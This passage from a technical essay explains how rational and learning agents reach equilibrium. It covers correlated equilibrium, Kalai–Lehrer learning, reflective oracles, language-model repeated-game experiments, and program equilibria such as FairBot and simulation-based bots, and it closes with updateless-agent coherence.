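Σ_g P_A(g) · u_A(π_A, g),

where *g* ranges over the policies Ben might have and *P_A* is her prior over them. A Nash equilibrium requires π_A to maximise u_A(π_A, π_B), where π_B is the policy Ben actually has. Two policies that are each best by their owner's prior therefore need not form an equilibrium if the priors are wrong about the other player. Anyone who expects rational players to be in equilibrium has to explain how their expectations came to match.

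### Common priors and correlated equilibrium

Ann and Ben could meet every day if they both saw the same coin toss each morning and went to the park on heads and the café on tails. After heads, Ann expects Ben at the park, so she would do worse by going to the café. Each gets 1.5 a day on average. In the Nash equilibrium where they randomise separately, each goes to their favourite place two-thirds of the time and gets an average of 2/3 a day.

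The coin gives them a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that, if someone drew a combination from it and told each player only that player's own action, each would do best to follow the instruction, provided the others followed theirs. A traffic light serves the same purpose as the coin for two drivers who would otherwise both go straight. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are statistically independent.

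Robert Aumann, in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), showed that players need no coin or traffic light if they share a prior. In his model, a state of the world specifies everything, including what each player does. All players start with the same prior over states, each learns something about the true state, and each takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has learned. The distribution of actions under the common prior is then a correlated equilibrium. This is because in every situation where Ann goes to the park, the park is her best choice given her information, so it is also best on average over all those situations. The definition of correlated equilibrium requires this of an instruction to go to the park.

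The argument fails if the priors differ, as they did for the two drivers who both went straight because each expected the other to swerve. Aumann defended the common prior by arguing that people should assign different probabilities only if they have different information. Even if one accepts this as a standard of rationality, it provides no method for players who started with different priors to arrive at a shared one.

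### Learning without a prior

Players can also approach correlated equilibrium without a prior, by correcting their past mistakes. A player's regret for not having replaced action *a* with *b* is the extra payoff it would have received by choosing *b* in every round where it chose *a*, divided by the total number of rounds played. This calculation holds the other players' actions fixed. A player is a *no-regret* learner if every such regret eventually falls to zero or below.

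Ann has high regret. On 200 of the 300 days, she goes to the park while Ben is at the café. Going to the café on those days would have earned her 1 each time, so her regret for not doing so is 200/300, or about 0.67. On the other 100 days, she goes to the café while Ben is at the park. Going to the park would have earned her 2 each time, so her regret for not doing so is also 200/300, or about 0.67.

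Suppose that no player has any regret. If we draw one past round at random and tell each player only what it did in that round, a player told "*a*" could gain on average by switching to *b* only if its regret for not having made that replacement were positive. The record of past play is therefore a correlated equilibrium, at least approximately. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), gave a simple rule that achieves this if everyone uses it. Each player switches away from its last action with a probability proportional to its regret for not having switched before. The long-run frequencies of play then approach the set of correlated equilibria, though the players' actions need not settle down. If players compare their results only with what a single action would have brought throughout, they are sure to reach only a larger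 set, the *coarse* correlated equilibria.

The regret calculation keeps the other players' moves fixed, so it is a poor guide for an agent that others can predict. In the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, an agent that always cooperates gets 2 per round and has a regret of 1, because defecting against a cooperator would have earned 3. But if the agent had defected, its copy would have defected too, and both would have received 1.

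### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed what a prior must contain for learning to lead to the stronger kind of equilibrium. In their model, players repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs and see every move. Each player starts with a prior over the strategies the others might use. A strategy here assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history of play, so it is a policy in the sense used so far. Each player chooses the strategy that maximises its expected payoff under its prior, with later rounds usually counting for less.

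The crucial assumption is that each prior contains a *grain of truth*. Precisely, any event with positive probability under the players' actual strategies must also have positive probability under each player's beliefs. A prior meets this condition if it assigns some probability, however small, to the others' actual strategies. Ann's prior in the lunch game fails because Ben is certain to repeat café, café, park forever, but any particular infinite sequence has probability zero under her theory that he chooses independently each day with an unknown probability.

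If the players' priors contain a grain of truth, their forecasts eventually become accurate. Suppose Ann's prior gives probability *w* to Ben's actual strategy. The probability she assigns to any history is then at least *w* times its true probability. If she scores her forecasts by their logarithm, as in Dai's urn example, her expected total score over the whole game is at most ln(1/*w*) below that of someone who knew Ben's strategy. For *w* = 1/1,000 the bound is about 6.9. She can therefore make only a limited number of serious errors, although we can't tell from this bound when she will make the last one.

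Each player's strategy is then the best one given nearly correct forecasts. Therefore, for any amount, however small, there is a round after which play stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than that amount by changing strategy.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma like the one Kalai and Lehrer used as an illustration, players can reach equilibrium without learning each other's full strategies. Suppose Ann and Ben each expect the other to cooperate until some round and then defect forever, or to start defecting sooner if their opponent does, and each gives every possible stopping round some probability. The best reply to such a belief is a strategy of the same kind, so both priors contain a grain of truth. Say Ann's best reply is to defect from round 10 on, and Ben's is to defect from round 15 on. They cooperate for nine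 rounds, Ann defects in the tenth, and both defect after that. Ann never finds out when Ben would have stopped cooperating, but she correctly predicts that he will keep defecting. The result is an equilibrium, though both would have preferred to go on cooperating.

### Where the resemblance to updateless agents ends

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) explains why players who are all learning still have a fixed target to learn about. Once a player's prior, its way of updating and its way of choosing are fixed, they determine what it will do after every possible history. Its actions may change every round, but they all come from a single strategy that was settled before the first round, and the other players are learning about that strategy.

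Kalai and Lehrer's players are close to updateless agents, since each could choose its whole strategy at the start using a frozen prior. Updating after every round would lead to the same play, because opponents respond only to players' actual moves, whereas Omega responds to what a player would have done in another branch. Freezing the prior therefore neither helps nor prevents convergence in this setting.

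The theorem does not apply when opponents respond to a prediction of the agent's policy. Suppose Ben is replaced by a predictor who reads Ann's policy before the first round and then makes the same move he foresees her making in each round. Ann has the same prior as before, so she cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, and the predictor does the same. To Ann, he looks like someone who happened to stop cooperating in the same round as she did, which her prior allowed. Her forecasts are accurate from then on, and she gets 1 per round.

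If her policy had been to cooperate throughout, she would have received 2 per round. But her prior contains no opponents whose moves depend on her policy, and she observes nothing that suggests one. The prior gives enough weight to what actually happens to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, but it is wrong about what she would have received under other policies. In the formula for her expected payoff, the sum over *g* uses the same probabilities whichever π_A she considers. An updateless agent that allows for predictors has to let those probabilities vary with its policy, and Kalai and Lehrer's proof does not cover that case. Players that can read each other's programs need a different equilibrium concept, called program equilibrium.

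The theorem also helps little with a threat that someone carries out only once. It guarantees good forecasts only in the long run, so a frozen prior that is badly wrong about the first encounter may lead to an irreversible loss before there is anything to learn from.

### Can each prior contain the other player?

A prior that gives some probability to every strategy a player could reasonably use may still fail the grain-of-truth condition. The other player's best strategy depends on a prior of the same kind, and may not be among the strategies the first prior includes.

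In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins a point from Ben if the sides match and loses one if they differ. Suppose that her prior gives some probability to every strategy that a computer program could carry out, and that the strategy she finds best is also one of these and involves no randomness. A program could then work out her next move from the history of play and show the other side. If Ben uses this strategy, Ann loses every round, and because her prior gives it some probability, she will come to expect to go on losing. But she could do better by tossing her coin, which wins half the time on average against any strategy, so her strategy was not the best by her prior.

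If Ann's best strategy involves no randomness, it therefore lies outside her list. If Ben's prior covers only the same list, it gives no weight to what she really does. John Nachbar proved general results of this kind in 1997 and 2005. In *Impossibility of predicting* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a related obstacle. In some very simple games, rational players who don't know each other's exact payoffs almost never learn to predict each other, even roughly, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

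Thomas Norman reduced the problem in 2022 by requiring players to predict well only along the path that play actually takes. Kang reports that an obstacle remains in games where every player can guarantee more by randomising than they would get by committing to one predictable action and letting the others choose their best reply. Matching pennies is one of these games, since a predictable player always loses and a randomising one breaks even on average. The obstacle doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player that commits to defecting gets a payoff of 1, the most it can guarantee.

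In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Foster and Young suggested a way to do without the grain-of-truth assumption. Their players act on a hypothesis about their opponents, test it often against recent play, and adopt a new one when it fails. With suitable tests, play is close to equilibrium most of the time. Such a player would soon notice that Ben's choices follow a three-day pattern and replace the hypothesis that they are independent. Ann doesn't do this because her prior gives every alternative to independence zero probability.

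### Reflective oracles

A better way of randomising can also get around Nachbar's difficulty. Two programs, A and B, that try to predict each other by simulation will never finish, because A has to simulate B simulating A, and so on. A program that could always predict its own output could also return the opposite, which is a contradiction. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano therefore introduced an imaginary device in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A program can query it about whether another program, which may use the same device, returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. The device answers "yes" if the probability is greater than *p* and "no" if it is smaller, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

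Suppose a program queries a device about whether the program itself will return 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of what the device answers. Either fixed answer is wrong, because the program always returns 0 if the answer is always "yes" and always returns 1 if it is always "no". But if the device answers "yes" half the time, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the device is allowed to answer randomly. *Reflective Oracles* proves that some device of this kind gives consistent answers to all such questions at once.

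In matching pennies, Ann can ask the oracle whether Ben is more likely to show heads or tails, and Ben can ask the same about her. If Ben were more likely to show heads, Ann would show heads, and Ben would then want to show tails. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players are equally likely to show heads or tails, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. A program designed to compute Ann's next move and do the opposite now fails, because her move depends on a random answer that the program can't determine in advance.

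In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied the idea to the problem that Kalai and Lehrer had left open. Their class of environments contains everything a program can do with access to a reflective oracle. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the central result, that a Bayesian agent with a suitable prior over this class has an optimal policy that is computable with the oracle. The class therefore includes environments containing other, equally powerful Bayesian agents, so each agent can assign some probability to the policies the others actually follow.

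In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 work did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. That work concentrated on unknown games and on a different kind of player. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. If players know which repeated game they are in and follow the best strategy under such a prior, they converge to approximate Nash equilibria, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

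When the players don't know the game, the convergence result covers players who use *Thompson sampling*. Such a player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again, so it may try actions that the best policy by its prior never would. An agent that strictly follows that best policy may avoid an action because its prior makes the action look bad, and so never discover that the prior was wrong. The broadest result therefore does not show that agents will converge in an unknown game if each follows the best policy by a frozen prior.

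The strategies in this class are *limit-computable*, which means a program can produce a series of approximations that approaches the right answer, but nobody can tell in general how close the current approximation is. Wyeth and colleagues present computability theory as a conceptual tool for a problem in game theory. Real players would have to rely on approximations of unknown quality.

The players must also use the same oracle. In the lunch game, one reflective oracle might have both programs go to the park, while another might have both go to the café. If Ann and Ben consult different oracles, they may still end up in different places. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point for the players' beliefs about each other. The construction proves that mutually consistent priors exist, which earlier results had put in doubt. But it does not explain how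 separately built agents would come to have them, because it assumes a shared oracle, which partly takes the place of Aumann's common prior.

### Language models in repeated games

Kang tested whether existing language models play as the learning theory predicts. The theoretical part relaxes Kalai and Lehrer's requirement that players always choose the best action given their beliefs, and lets a player draw one hypothesis about its opponent from its current beliefs and choose the best reply to that. The player's beliefs must cover a finite set of opponent strategies that includes the true one. If the wrong strategies also predict distinguishably different moves along the path of play, the player becomes sure of the true one, and play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. The theorem excludes matching pennies and similar games.

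In the experiments, two copies of the model Qwen 3.5-27B played 200-round matches against each other, 20 for each combination of game and method. With the first method, the model chose an action directly. With the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then replied to it. With the third, called the planner, it sampled a hypothesis about the opponent's whole strategy and compared its own possible strategies over the next 20 rounds. Kang measured the share of rounds 161 to 180 in which both players' moves fitted an equilibrium.

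The games included the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, which has the same structure as Ann and Ben's lunch. In Promo, firms can take turns running promotions and punish each other with a price war. In Samaritan, one player decides whether to help another who may work or shirk. In Lemons, a seller chooses the quality of the goods and a buyer decides whether to buy. In the first experiment, Kang counted moves that fitted any of several equilibria. In the second, the prompt described one cooperative equilibrium and told each player to "strongly expect" the other to follow it, and Kang counted only moves that fitted it. Each cell gives the percentages for direct choice, predict-then-reply and the planner, in that order.

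| Game | Any listed equilibrium | The equilibrium in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 60 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 92.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 60 / 100 / 87.8 | 0 / 100 / 98 |
| Promo | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 94.8 |
| Samaritan | 64.5 / 100 / 97.2 | 0 / 0 / 93.3 |
| Lemons | 0 / 100 / 89.8 | 0 / 0 / 93.5 |

In a third experiment, the players had to infer the payoffs from noisy observations of their own results. The planner still followed the equilibrium in the prompt between 71 and 98 percent of the time. Predict-then-reply never did, and direct choice did so 5 percent of the time in one game and never in the others.

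These results are good evidence that a model can keep to a cooperative equilibrium if it plans ahead and has the right expectations about its opponent, but much weaker evidence that models will form those expectations on their own. In the second experiment, the prompts gave both players matching expectations, and in all of the experiments each player faced a copy of itself using the same method. Pairing two models from different developers, with different expectations about how opponents behave, would be a harder test of the theory.

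Kang's explanation of one result also doesn't fit the payoffs. With predict-then-reply, the model cooperated perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma when the prompt described cooperation. Kang attributes this to cooperation being consistent with mutual best replies under optimistic beliefs. In the payoffs Kang used, cooperating with a cooperator brings 3 and defecting against one brings 5, so a player that predicted cooperation and chose the best reply for that round would have defected. The model must have been doing something other than following the rule the theorem describes.

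### Optimisers that expect no reply

Ann's mistake in the lunch game was to treat Ben as part of a stationary environment. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that most AI research makes the same mistake. Developers train and test systems on data and benchmarks that don't change in response to what the systems do. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other systems adapt to it, and the regularities it learned may disappear.

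Trivedi and colleagues consider the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The standard model of a single learner treats these probabilities as independent of the learner's policy, but they change when other agents adapt to that policy. In one of their hypothetical examples, competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants, although every system is doing what its designers asked. Trivedi and colleagues call such optimisation *self-undermining*, because the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern, the more reason it gives others to change that pattern. They expect the problem to get worse as systems become more capable.

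A frozen prior doesn't commit an agent to this mistake. Kalai and Lehrer's players can choose their strategies once, using a prior that includes opponents who respond to them, and an updateless agent's prior can also include opponents who predict it. Trivedi and colleagues describe the extreme case of their "solipsistic superintelligence" as a system that can anticipate everything except the response to its own deployment. Such a system would unsurprisingly cooperate badly. More contentiously, they claim that current training methods, carried further, would produce something close to it. Their position paper supports this claim with arguments and examples of existing systems rather than a new experiment.

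## Equilibria between agents that can read each other's policies, 2004–2025

Kalai and Lehrer's players learn about each other only from past moves, so their theorem is of little use for two agents who meet once. But if agents fix their policies in advance, they may be able to read each other's policies before acting. Each agent can then make its action depend on the other's policy, which can produce cooperation where players who only choose actions would never cooperate.

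Suppose Ann and Ben play this prisoner's dilemma once. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

### Programs that cooperate with copies

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code and returns an action, or a probability for each action. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee and J.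 V. Howard had each described such a program in the 1980s.

If Ann and Ben both submit this program, each gets 3. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 1, so she has no reason to change her program, and neither does Ben. In the original game, Ann could switch to defecting without changing Ben's action, but here she would have to submit a different program, and Ben's program would then defect too.

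The equilibrium depends on the programs doing what their code prescribes. Once Ann's program finds that Ben's is a copy, Ben's program is certain to cooperate. An agent that chose its action at that point, taking Ben's cooperation as given, would defect and collect 5. But that agent would have different code, so Ben's program would not have cooperated with it. Cooperating here, like paying Omega, is part of a policy that was best when the agent chose it.

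This equilibrium is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two such programs will defect against each other if they differ only in their comments, which have no effect on what a program does. Caspar Oesterheld, who has worked on more robust alternatives, gave similar examples in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One programmer might leave an extra space, or write "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" where the other wrote "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but developers who write complicated programs separately are unlikely to produce identical ones. Even two updateless agents with the same method of deciding would fail a test for identical code if their code contained different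 priors.

Looser comparisons of the text also have problems. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. He thought the winner contained the right words but defected anyway. A player could instead list several programs to cooperate with, but someone would have to choose them in advance.

### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program *FairBot* cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must follow from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of whole numbers strong enough to describe how programs run. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

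The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with that rule. *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic, settles which one occurs. The theorem is that if a system of axioms can prove the statement "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. So a system can prove this statement only about a *P* that it can prove anyway, which is surprising because the statement looks harmless enough to be provable for every *P*, including false ones.

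Let *A* be the statement that Ann's FairBot cooperates with Ben's, and *B* the statement that Ben's cooperates with Ann's. The argument has three steps:

1. Ann's program cooperates if there is a proof of *B*, and the axioms can prove this from its code. They therefore prove "if *B* is provable, then *A*", and likewise "if *A* is provable, then *B*".
2. Anyone with a proof of "*A* and *B*" could derive a proof of each part. The axioms therefore prove "if '*A* and *B*' is provable, then *A* and *B*".
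3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "*A* and *B*".

So the proof exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft. The result depends on which action requires a proof. If each program instead defected only when it could prove that the other would defect, the same three steps would show that both defect.

FairBot as described might search forever, because no general method can determine that a statement has no proof. A practical version would check all proofs up to some length and then stop. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches, and two of these programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The programs also don't need to have the same text. FairBots written in different programming languages will cooperate, and so will many that use different axioms.

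FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault. Their deliberately silly illustration is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus resembles an unconditional cooperator because it could have mutated into something worse but was never going to, yet nobody thinks the patient should repay it by infecting others.

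Their second program, *PrudentBot*, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against unconditional cooperators. The second proof needs an extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects only when there is no proof that its opponent will cooperate, and an inconsistent system would prove everything, so proving that FairBot ever defects requires assuming consistency.

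No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program *X*, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except *X*. Barasz and colleagues argue that one wouldn't expect to meet such an opponent in practice, but this is a judgement about which opponents are likely, so the best policy again depends on the prior.

### Cooperation by simulation

Proving things about a program is feasible only if its code is reasonably easy to analyse. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. One can still run the network to see what it does, but two programs that simply run each other will never finish. Reflective oracles avoid this problem.

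Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, used randomness to stop programs that simulate each other from looping forever. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move.

Suppose Ann and Ben both submit this program with ε = 0.1. Ann's program may run Ben's, which may run Ann's again, but each run has a 10 percent chance of ending the chain. The chain contains 1/ε = 10 runs on average, counting the first, and exceeds 50 only about once in 200 games. The last program in the chain cooperates outright and every earlier one copies it, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program with *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

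If Ben always defects, the randomness lowers Ann's expected payoff. Her program cooperates with probability ε and gets 0 when it does, so she expects 1 − ε, or 0.9, compared with the 1 she would get by always defecting. Ben expects (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 5 = 1 + 4ε, or 1.4, which is still less than the 3 he would have got by cooperating.

Ben might do better by defecting only occasionally, say with a small probability *d*. His program can't tell whether it is running for real or inside Ann's simulation, so it defects equally often in both. Defecting for real raises his payoff from 3 to 5. Defecting in the simulation makes Ann's program defect too, which lowers his payoff from 3 to 0 and happens with probability (1 − ε)*d*. If we ignore the rare games in which he does both, his expected gain is

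2d − 3(1 − ε)d = (3ε − 1)d.

The exact gain is smaller by (1 − ε)*d*². Defecting therefore never increases a player's payoff if ε is at most 1/3, so two such programs are in equilibrium. With a smaller ε, a program loses less against defectors, but the chains are longer.

The table gives the expected payoffs of the four programs against various opponents, with ε = 0.1 for the simulating program.

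| Program | Exact copy of itself | Itself with the code rewritten | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Simulation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that proof-based and simulation-based programs can also cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, a simulating opponent will certainly cooperate too, since it either copies FairBot's action or cooperates outright. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and the simulating program would then cooperate as well, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. PrudentBot needs a small change, because a simulating program sometimes cooperates with a defector. It must require only that its opponent defect against defectors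 with a probability of, say, 90 percent. The copy-only program and each of these other programs defect against each other.

This is good evidence that cooperation can survive differences in design, although researchers have no formal definition of the robustness they want. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who came to see his work at a conference found this strange. All of these programs were also designed for a game in which mutual cooperation is the obvious goal.

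### The folk theorem for commitments

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) asked which payoffs players can reach in any two-player game if they can make their commitments conditional on each other's. Two of the researchers, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, had proved the learning theorem in 1993. In one of the paper's examples, a divorcing couple face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive toward everyone else. Hiring two flexible lawyers is an equilibrium, because a spouse who does anything else will face an aggressive opponent.

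Conditional commitments can easily contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting a commitment depend only on the other player's commitment, not on the resulting action. A program that reads its opponent's code also meets this requirement.

Their theorem applies to every two-player game with a finite number of actions. For any such game, there is a set of possible commitments that lets the players reach, in some equilibrium, every pair of average payoffs that a lottery over pairs of actions can produce and that gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee themselves. Players can also choose an action in the ordinary way, without committing.

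In the proof, each player's commitment specifies a lottery over pairs of actions, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both specify the same lottery, they add their numbers, drop any whole part, and use the remainder to draw the pair of actions. As long as Ben picks his number at random, the remainder is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever Ann picks, so she can't influence the draw. If the lotteries differ, both players use their fallback actions. Each chooses a fallback that limits the other to what the other could have guaranteed anyway, so neither gains by proposing a different lottery.

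In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann and Ben can each guarantee themselves 1 by defecting. The equilibria therefore include payoffs of 3 for both and 1 for both. They also include 4 for Ann and 1.5 for Ben, which they get if Ben always cooperates and Ann defects half the time. Ann's equilibrium payoff can be as high as 4⅓, which leaves Ben with 1.

Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs that randomise independently of each other. That restriction matters in another of Kalai and colleagues' games, in which two players can each fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. With a shared lottery that picks one of them to fight, with equal chances, they average 5 each. If each player independently fights with probability *p*, each expects 10*p* − 8*p*², which is at most 3.125.

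### What simulation can achieve

Programs that only simulate each other can't reach all of these equilibria. Cooper and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2025, illustrate one difficulty with a game of trust. Ann has $3 and can keep it or send it to Ben. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Ben either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose Ann's program simulates Ben's once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If Ben's program is greedy with probability *q*, he expects

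(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q².

This is highest at *q* = 1/4, where he gets $2.25 instead of the $2 he would get by always being fair. But if Ann's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair, Ben expects (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is below $2 for any *q* above zero, so he does best by always returning the $4.

With three players, simulation may never end. If each program acts outright with probability ε and otherwise runs both of the others, the number of simulations can grow at every level. With ε = 0.1, the process has a one-in-nine chance of finishing.

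Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one smaller than ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, itself included, giving them the sequence with enough numbers removed from the start to lower their count. Every branch of simulation must therefore end. The simulations form an imaginary repeated game, and each program can respond to the game's whole history. The programs can therefore reach every combination of payoffs that a shared lottery can produce, provided each player gets strictly more than the others could hold it down to. The expected running time is finite if the programs store the results of simulations instead of repeating them.

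Without shared random numbers, agents cannot reach some equilibria. For example, suppose three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10, but a lone defector escapes with 14 and leaves the others nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. A single lawyer achieves nothing against a defector, so the other two pirates must hire lawyers at the same time to punish one. This is easy if they see the same imaginary history.

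If the programs randomise separately, the first pirate's program can defect only when its chain of simulations is long, and the second can detect this only when its chain is longer still. Cooper and colleagues choose the longest threshold that the first pirate's chain reaches at least three-quarters of the time. To deter defection there, the second pirate's chain would have to pass that threshold at least three-quarters of the time too. But the second pirate could then defect at those lengths. To deter that, the first pirate's chain would have to go further still equally often, which contradicts the choice of threshold. Full cooperation is therefore impossible for separately randomising programs that use each other's code only by running it and don't use endless loops as threats. In games where each player's payoff is a sum of contributions from each player's action, independent randomness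 is enough.

### What the players must be able to check

A copy-only program needs the opponent's exact text, and a proof-based program needs code that it can analyse. A simulating program only has to run the opponent's code, but it must be able to choose the code's inputs, including the random numbers, and the code must not be able to detect that it is in a simulation. The version with shared random numbers also checks whether the opponent's program uses private randomness, so that it can punish programs that do.

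All three methods require the code that a player reads to be the code that the other player runs. If Ben shows Ann one program and uses another, her simulations are useless. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, and the theorems don't show how to achieve one. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld imagined a charity that publishes the code of an AI system that manages its donations. Others could then take that code into account, but he added that the charity could also deploy the system without revealing anything about it.

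Some agents may also have private information that they would rather not reveal. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend simulation to players who can commit to reveal such information if others do the same. Their programs also use a shared source of randomness to ensure they halt.

### Choosing among the equilibria

Commitment makes many equilibria possible, but it doesn't determine which one the players reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither player can get more than 1 against the other's program. Ann may also prefer an equilibrium that gives her 4 and Ben 1.5, while Ben prefers one with those payoffs swapped.

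Suppose Ann is choosing between two programs. One proposes that both always cooperate. The other insists on the arrangement that gives her 4, and defects if Ben's program won't accept it. She thinks Ben's program will accept either proposal with probability *p*, and will otherwise accept only equal terms. Proposing equal terms is worth 3 to her, while insisting on 4 is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, so she should insist if *p* is above two-thirds. If she and Ben each put *p* at 80 percent, both will insist, expecting 3.4, and both will get 1. This happens even though each program can read the other perfectly, because the players choose their programs before the programs read each other.

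Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require "a high degree of coordination". They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large, perhaps infinite, stock of contracts. A sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They are unlikely to choose the same contract without talking, but a non-binding conversation would probably be enough. This seems plausible when both sides mainly want the sale to happen. It is less clear that talking would help Ann and Ben, since each would gain by convincing the other that they will never accept equal terms.

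Proof-based programs face the same problem outside the prisoner's dilemma. Barasz and colleagues write that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining problem, but don't help to solve it. In their example, three agents must divide a prize and lose it unless a majority accepts some division. Each agent can read the others' code but still needs a reason to expect one division over another. If it chooses its program using a frozen prior, that reason has to come from the prior. If the others favour a different division, the agent can compromise only if its program already allows for that.

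## Whether an agent that chooses only once is coherent

An agent that relies this heavily on its prior should have a good reason to weigh policies by a prior at all. The usual reason is consistency, since the axioms of expected utility rule out conflicts between choices, such as those of the computer buyer who pays to trade in a circle. But Vladimir Nesov, who invented counterfactual mugging, has argued that the axioms have nothing to rule out for an updateless agent, because it makes only one decision, about its policy, and has no other decision for that one to conflict with. Its later actions may look incoherent one at a time, as when it hands over $100 for nothing, but they only carry out that decision.

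One could still ask what the agent would have chosen from a different set of policies, and require those answers to fit together. Nesov replies that this means imagining that someone bans most policies just before the agent chooses and that the agent takes the ban into account, when no such thing happens. So the agent's preferences need not take the form of probabilities multiplied by utilities. For instance, the agent might strictly prefer tossing a coin between two policies to adopting either one. Expected utility doesn't allow this, because the value of the toss lies between the values of the two policies.

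One way to argue that such an agent is coherent is to use Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from axioms about preferences between actions. One suggestion in the discussion of *On expected utility, part 4* is to treat policies as Savage's actions. But the theorem then requires the agent to have preferences over a great many policies it will never be offered, and Nesov denies that it must have them.

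Nesov thinks that any decision theory should include some kind of coherence between decisions, and that pure updatelessness lacks a concept of it. He also thinks that expected utility wrongly assumes updating, and that neither can refute the other as it stands.

### Undominated policies

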